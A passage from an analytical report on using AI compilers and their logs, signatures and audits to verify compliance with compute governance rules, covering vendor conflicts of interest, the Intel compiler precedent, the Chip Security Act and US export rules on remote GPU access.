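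This route would give NVIDIA the most power over other companies. maderix argues that the compiler is about half of NVIDIA's competitive advantage, along with its libraries and 5.9 million developers. If NVIDIA held the signing keys, it could refuse code from rival tools such as Mojo, which is made by a company that Qualcomm agreed to buy in June 2026. An independent signer would reduce that risk but would also give NVIDIA much less reason to cooperate.

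Customers who disliked the restriction might move to AMD. maderix reports that AMD's MI355X came within 10% of NVIDIA's B200 in some inference tests, so the threat is credible. A rule that covered every large vendor would remove most of this risk.

A verifier for any machine code would let independent compilers, assemblers and AI agents keep producing kernels, as long as it could analyse their output. Developers would need to add preconditions, rewrite some computed jumps and occasionally undo a compiler's optimisation, as Mai and colleagues did. Most of this work would fall to the few groups that write widely used libraries.

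The verifier needs an accurate model of what each SASS instruction does. The instruction format is mostly known from the work of Gai and of Ma and He, and *CuLifter* (2026) lifts GPU binaries into a typed IR, which is easier to analyse. But someone can know the format without knowing every effect of an instruction, and a mistake about one rare instruction could let a forbidden program through. NVIDIA could settle such questions from its internal documents. Without NVIDIA's help, the verifier should probably reject any instruction that its developers haven't tested thoroughly.

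On older GPUs, an inspector could supplement the verifier with software attestation. *SAGE* (2023) needs no special hardware to confirm that code on an NVIDIA A100 is unmodified, even if other software on the GPU or the host is malicious. It could show that an approved kernel ran when the inspector asked for it, but it couldn't rule out that the owner ran other code at other times.

NVIDIA has the least to gain from this route because it would get no extra control over compilers, although it could keep selling to customers who insist on their own tools. A cloud provider could build a first version for the GPUs it already has. It could start with the matrix kernels, which do most of the arithmetic and were the easiest for Honeycomb to validate.

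## Who would operate the check: policy proposals and precedents

No published proposal appears to name the compiler as the place to check AI workloads. The closest ones rely on the chip, on cloud providers' records, or on inspectors who read code. Several need information that a compiler has, so a compiler could be part of a larger scheme.

The technical literature mostly leaves open who would run such a scheme. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce an international AI agreement, divides an agreement into rules, institutions and technical mechanisms. It covers only the mechanisms and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are hard to ignore when the mechanism belongs to a company with competitors and a home government.

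### Where a compiler would fit

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed adding a security module to AI chips. The module would let a chip work only if its firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules required an operating licence, the chip had a current one. A compiler's signature could be one requirement for valid software. The module would then have to check every executable as it loads, as well as the system software at start-up.

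Petrie (2025) proposes off-switches made of thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, each of which enables the logic around it only if it has recently received an authorization. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded and in an unknown place. A regulator could not tell from these circuits what the chip computes, but it could require the owner to submit last month's compiler log and run counts before renewing the authorization. An owner who didn't submit them would eventually lose use of the chip, even if the compiler never refused a program.

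*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a more ambitious device called a flexHEG, with a "guarantee processor" that produces verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) considers a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale uses, and enforcing that rule would not require a compiler. A rule against backward passes would be much harder for a small processor to apply to raw machine code. The compiler could help by attaching a short proof of compliance to each executable, as in Necula's scheme, so that the guarantee processor would only have to check the proof.

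*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that sign certificates about their work, for example that particular code and data produced a certain model. A chip can certify which executable it ran, but an inspector wants to know which model code the executable was compiled from. A compiler could sign a statement that links the hash of the HLO graph to the hash of the executable, and the certificate could include both. The signed compute accounting that O'Gara and colleagues discuss has a similar gap, which the compiler could fill by supplying the FLOP per run while the chip supplies the number of runs.

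Certificates only help with computers that their owners have declared. For undeclared computers, the same 2025 paper considers "compliance-locked" chips, which refuse forbidden workloads and resist tampering wherever they are. A compiler doesn't make chips easier to tamper-proof, and the paper warns that tamper-proofing faces major technical challenges and serious tradeoffs.

The least technical option is to have inspectors read the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors with access to large amounts of code could classify workloads without the research that a flexHEG requires, though with less privacy and security. A compiler would make the inspectors' work easier, because PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow programs all reach XLA in much the same form. Software could search the graphs first and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

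*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how the operator of a computing cluster can prove to an auditor that it ran no undeclared workloads, but not whether the declared workloads comply with the rules. A compiler record is good evidence about submitted programs but no evidence about programs compiled elsewhere, so the two methods would complement each other well.

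The Effective Altruism Forum post *what if we enforced ai model safety at the level of gpus* suggests that GPUs enforce safety requirements on open-weight models, which developers release without the monitoring that closed models have. This proposal would gain little from a compiler because the runtime normally loads the weights after compilation. A model with its safeguards intact and a copy with the safeguards trained away can have identical graphs, so the check would have to examine the weights as they are loaded.

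Other proposals rely on the companies that rent out chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes four roles for cloud providers: securing AI systems, keeping records for policymakers, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. A provider already knows who its customers are and how many chip-hours they buy, but it usually knows much less about what they run, which a compiler record would show. For TPUs and Trainium, one company could then hold the customer's identity, billing records and program.

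### Google and Amazon as their own inspectors

That concentration creates a conflict of interest. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Amazon trains its Nova models on Trainium. Both companies have invested in Anthropic, which uses both chips and sells models that compete with theirs. A vendor that logged large training runs on its chips would therefore record its own runs, those of a company it partly owns, and those of its rivals.

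The check would be weakest against the vendor. To remove an inspection routine from libtpu, a customer would have to patch a closed binary, whereas Google's engineers have the source code and could quickly build a copy without the routine. Google is also one of the few organisations likely to do training runs large enough to concern a regulator.

A vendor could also misuse the check against customers, by reading a rival's graphs or delaying its approvals. If a customer with 8,192 chips waited two days for approval of a new kernel and had nothing else to run, it would lose about 393,000 chip-hours and have trouble proving that the delay was deliberate.

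### Intel's compiler

A vendor's compiler has disadvantaged some of its users before. In the 2000s, many developers chose Intel's compiler because it produced fast programs for PCs, including those with processors from Intel's competitor AMD. The compiler could put several versions of a function into the same program, along with a dispatcher, a short routine that picked one version when the program ran. The faster versions used newer instructions that process several numbers at once.

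AMD's processors supported many of those instructions too, but Intel's dispatcher also read the processor maker's name and generally picked a slower version if it wasn't "GenuineIntel". The program still gave correct answers, so a developer who tested it on an AMD machine would probably have concluded that the processor was slow.

Outsiders found this without Intel's source code. AMD made the accusation in an antitrust suit in 2005, and Agner Fog, a Danish computer scientist who writes manuals on program optimisation, documented the behaviour from compiled code. Processors from a third company, VIA, allowed another kind of test because users could change the manufacturer name they report. In 2008, a reviewer at Ars Technica changed the name on one VIA chip to Intel's, and its memory score in a popular benchmark rose by almost half. The review didn't establish which compiler had built the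 benchmark, so it is weaker evidence about Intel than Fog's work.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Intel in December 2009 over this and other practices, and settled the case in 2010. Intel had to tell developers that its compiler might not optimise equally well for other companies' processors. It also had to spend up to $10 million reimbursing developers who wanted to recompile their software with a different compiler. The settlement didn't require the dispatcher to treat all processors alike.

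The disclosure remedy depended on developers being able to switch to another compiler, such as Microsoft's or GCC, once they learned about the dispatcher. A TPU customer who learned that XLA's closed back end treated them unfairly would have no other compiler to switch to, and a compulsory compiler would make that permanent. A regulator that imposed one would need a stronger remedy than disclosure, such as the power to order changes to the code.

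The Intel case was also relatively easy to investigate. Intel publishes its instruction set, and anyone could disassemble a program and find the comparison with "GenuineIntel". But a compiler that left certain customers out of a log might produce the same executables for everyone. An investigator would then have to examine the compiler or find a run missing from the log.

### What an outside audit would need

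Outside auditors could reduce the conflict of interest. They would need to review the source and rebuild the compiler for every release, and they would also need evidence that the vendor was using the version they had approved.

Attestation could provide that evidence, and it suits compilation better than training. AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, but its attestation mostly covers the CPU side, so Ansari considers it less relevant to frontier AI. That limit matters less for XLA and neuronx-cc, which run on CPUs. Ansari's main concern about protected GPUs, that current versions don't support jobs spread over several GPUs, also matters less here, because one ordinary server can compile a program for thousands of chips and only that server needs protection.

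An auditor could then spot-check the log by recompiling some of the graphs. This is much easier than repeating the training because it requires neither the training data nor the customer's thousands of chips. The LessWrong post *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* warns that reproducing a run bit for bit requires every component to behave identically each time, including the data pipeline, communication between chips, and closed vendor code that outsiders can't fix.

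None of this would reveal a run that the vendor compiled on a different server and never logged. The web's certificate system had a similar problem, and its solution might work here. Websites prove their identity with certificates from a few hundred authorities, any of which could issue a false one. In 2011, attackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued themselves certificates for Google's sites. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, in which authorities submit certificates to public logs that make later deletions detectable. In 2015, these logs exposed a Symantec-owned authority that had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates from public authorities unless they come with proof that they were submitted to a log.

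An accelerator could likewise refuse to run an executable unless two independent organisations had logged its hash. Google's own training programs would need entries too. The logs could be public without exposing anyone's model, since a hash doesn't reveal the program.

The weakness is that Google also writes the firmware that would carry out the refusal. Anyone can inspect their own browser, but only Google can see what firmware runs on the TPUs in its data centers. The auditors would therefore have to check that firmware and occasionally visit the machines. US export controls might also obstruct a foreign auditor, because the controls on advanced chips extend to associated software and technology. A treaty would probably have to provide explicitly for access to the compiler's source.

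### Customers' secrets

A TPU or Trainium customer can currently compile on their own virtual machine, so the graph never has to leave it. A checkpoint on the vendor's servers would require customers to give the vendor the design of each model, which means that Anthropic, or any other AI company that rents these chips, would be giving its designs to a competitor.

A protected server would also help with this. The customer could verify the server's attestation and then send the graph encrypted, so the vendor's staff would have no ordinary way to read it. The customer would have to trust the processor's maker and the published compiler hash. If the compiler copied parts of the graph into the log, attestation would only confirm that the leaky compiler was running, which is another reason for an audit.

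The log could also contain much less than the graph. In the earlier example, a training step takes 3.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a competitor who read that figure could calculate that parameters times tokens equals 6.4 × 10¹⁸. The model might have 400 billion parameters and a batch of 16 million tokens, or 200 billion parameters and a batch of 32 million. The competitor would learn roughly how large the run was, but not the number of layers or their widths.

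Such an entry is enough to enforce a compute threshold but not a ban on training, because an inspector may need to read the graph. As a compromise, the customer could deposit an encrypted copy of the graph with a third party. The inspector could later use the hash in the log to confirm that the deposited graph was the original. To keep the customer from blocking an inspection by losing the key, the customer and the third party could each hold a backup, with rules on who may order the file opened. Governments would have to agree on those rules in advance, because a company under suspicion would have a strong incentive to dispute them.

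A compiler record is still less intrusive than some alternatives, because a compiler doesn't need the dataset. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more detailed form of verification that examines properties of the model or the dataset, such as whether the data includes high-risk content.

### Chips outside the vendor's cloud

All these arrangements are easier when the vendor keeps the hardware, and that is becoming less common. In December 2025, Broadcom, which helps Google develop TPUs, disclosed that Anthropic had ordered about $21 billion worth of TPU racks. Anthropic was buying the equipment, whereas most customers had rented TPUs. NVIDIA has always sold most of its GPUs outright.

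Customers who rent TPUs already have root access to the host, but Google could revoke it by changing its service. It can't do that to a rack in someone else's building, where the owner controls the network and can disconnect the machine. An online compiler service would work there only as long as the owner allowed it. The chip's firmware would have to reject unsigned programs, and executables would have to expire so that the owner couldn't keep running a stockpile of old ones.

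Amazon's "AI Factories," which AWS announced in December 2025, fall somewhere in between. AWS installs and operates computers, including ones with Trainium chips, inside a customer's data center, and the customer provides the building and power. AWS could keep control of the compiler and driver there, although the customer would control physical access to the building.

Some customers, such as militaries and intelligence agencies, wouldn't send their programs to any outside server. They could run an approved compiler on a sealed machine on site, and inspectors could collect its log in person. This would rely less on a network and more on the seal and the timing of visits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that chip audits in general need to happen at random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move incriminating equipment before inspectors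 arrive.

### The dispute over built-in controls

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is the most prominent attempt to require checks on AI chips. It would check where chips are, not what they run. Rehman reports that exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" to help verify that nobody had illegally diverted them. Rehman has no legal training but quotes at length from the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026.

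The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. A compiler that had to contact its vendor could conceivably count as a software mechanism if the contact helped confirm a chip's location. But the quoted provisions give Commerce no reason to ask for a record of workloads. They require reports of tampering with a mechanism, including attempts to disable or spoof it, and a workload check would need a similar rule.

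The timetable is slow by the standards of AI. The bill would require the first mechanisms within a year of enactment, whereas an earlier version from May 2025 allowed only 180 days. Commerce would then have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law this month, the stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030.

The Chip Security Act isn't law yet. In November, according to Rehman, legislators were negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, and committee members want to include those bills in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support makes some chip legislation more likely,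 but the final text may still leave out the Chip Security Act.

NVIDIA objected to built-in controls in an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber, who argued that chips should have neither kill switches nor back doors because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. The post cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s that let the authorities recover users' keys, and in which researchers found flaws. Reber accepted optional software that monitors a chip with its owner's knowledge and consent. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, so the company also needed to reassure customers.

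The objection to such controls goes beyond feasibility. According to Newsroom America's November 2026 summary of an MIT Technology Review report, NVIDIA privately told Representative Bill Foster, the bill's sponsor, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. That admission doesn't extend to a compiler checkpoint, because tracking a chip is far simpler than judging its workload.

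How much Reber's argument applies to a compiler depends on what the compiler does. A compiler that only keeps a log can't stop anyone's chips, although the log might be a target for theft. One that blocks certain programs from compiling is closer to a kill switch, but a customer's existing programs keep running. If the chip runs only signed executables that expire after a month, the compiler is almost a kill switch, because whoever controls the signing key could stop every chip within a month by declining to sign. An attacker who stole the key could also approve any program.

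Foreign buyers, such as a hospital in Brazil or a bank in Indonesia, might depend on a signature from a company in California, and the US government could order the company to withhold it. A treaty could spread the power to withhold signatures across several countries by requiring, say, keys from any three of five for a valid signature. Neither the company nor its government could then shut off another country on its own, though a coalition still could.

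### Remote access and the demand for workload records

Recent US export policy may do more to create a market for workload records than any proposal for on-chip checks. The Commerce Department said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore legally use one in another country.

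The Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows that gap. It requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), within one data center or across several linked ones.

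TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, about the peak speed of 760 H100s. Running at 40% of that speed, they would take about 13 months to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The US rule limits the computing power a customer can use at one time, while the European threshold applies to the total computation used to train a model, so a customer could stay within the US limit and eventually exceed the European threshold.

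A data center can mostly apply the TPP limit using its own contracts and billing records. The rule also requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including indirect ownership, as *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) also reports. A compiler can't identify a customer's owners. The device count in an HLO file could support a claim that a customer never used more than 760 chips at once, but the data center's scheduling software would show this more directly.

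The rule's exemption for "commercial recommender systems" is more relevant. It covers systems such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to display, because the Department of Commerce doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could use 5,000 H100s abroad to recommend products but would need a license to train a chatbot on them. The chips, the customer and the bill would be the same, so the data center would need some evidence of what the customer runs to tell the two uses apart.

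A compiler record could provide part of that evidence. Recommender systems commonly keep a table with a row of numbers for each user or product, and look up a few rows for each prediction. A recommender's graph might contain a lookup in a table with a billion rows and 128 columns, followed by fairly small matrix multiplications. A language model's table usually has a few hundred thousand rows, one for each token in its vocabulary, and the lookup is followed by many large multiplications. A simple search could tell these two examples apart.

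Newer recommenders are harder to distinguish from language models because some are transformers, as most language models are. A customer could also add a huge, useless table to a language model to make it look like a recommender. An inspector could catch crude attempts by checking how much of the arithmetic depends on the table. But the inspector couldn't tell from any graph whether the product is commercial or whether the customer uses its output for recommendations.

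A dated compiler log might also help to show when a data center's use changed. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers later changes in use, even by an owner who had no part in the original export. A data center that first ran recommenders for a Chinese customer and then switched to training a language model would presumably need a licence from that point. But most of the affected data centers use NVIDIA GPUs, and a log from ptxas would contain separate kernels instead of the whole model.

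The rule doesn't appear to require such a log. Its summary calls for customer due diligence and, for some exports to US-owned companies in five countries, exporter reports, but it doesn't mention workload records. The rule does, however, amend the recordkeeping part of the export regulations. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to obtain licences, and those that rely on the recommender exemption will have to decide for themselves what evidence to keep. The department is accepting public comments until January 19, so cloud companies can still ask it to specify what evidence would be enough.
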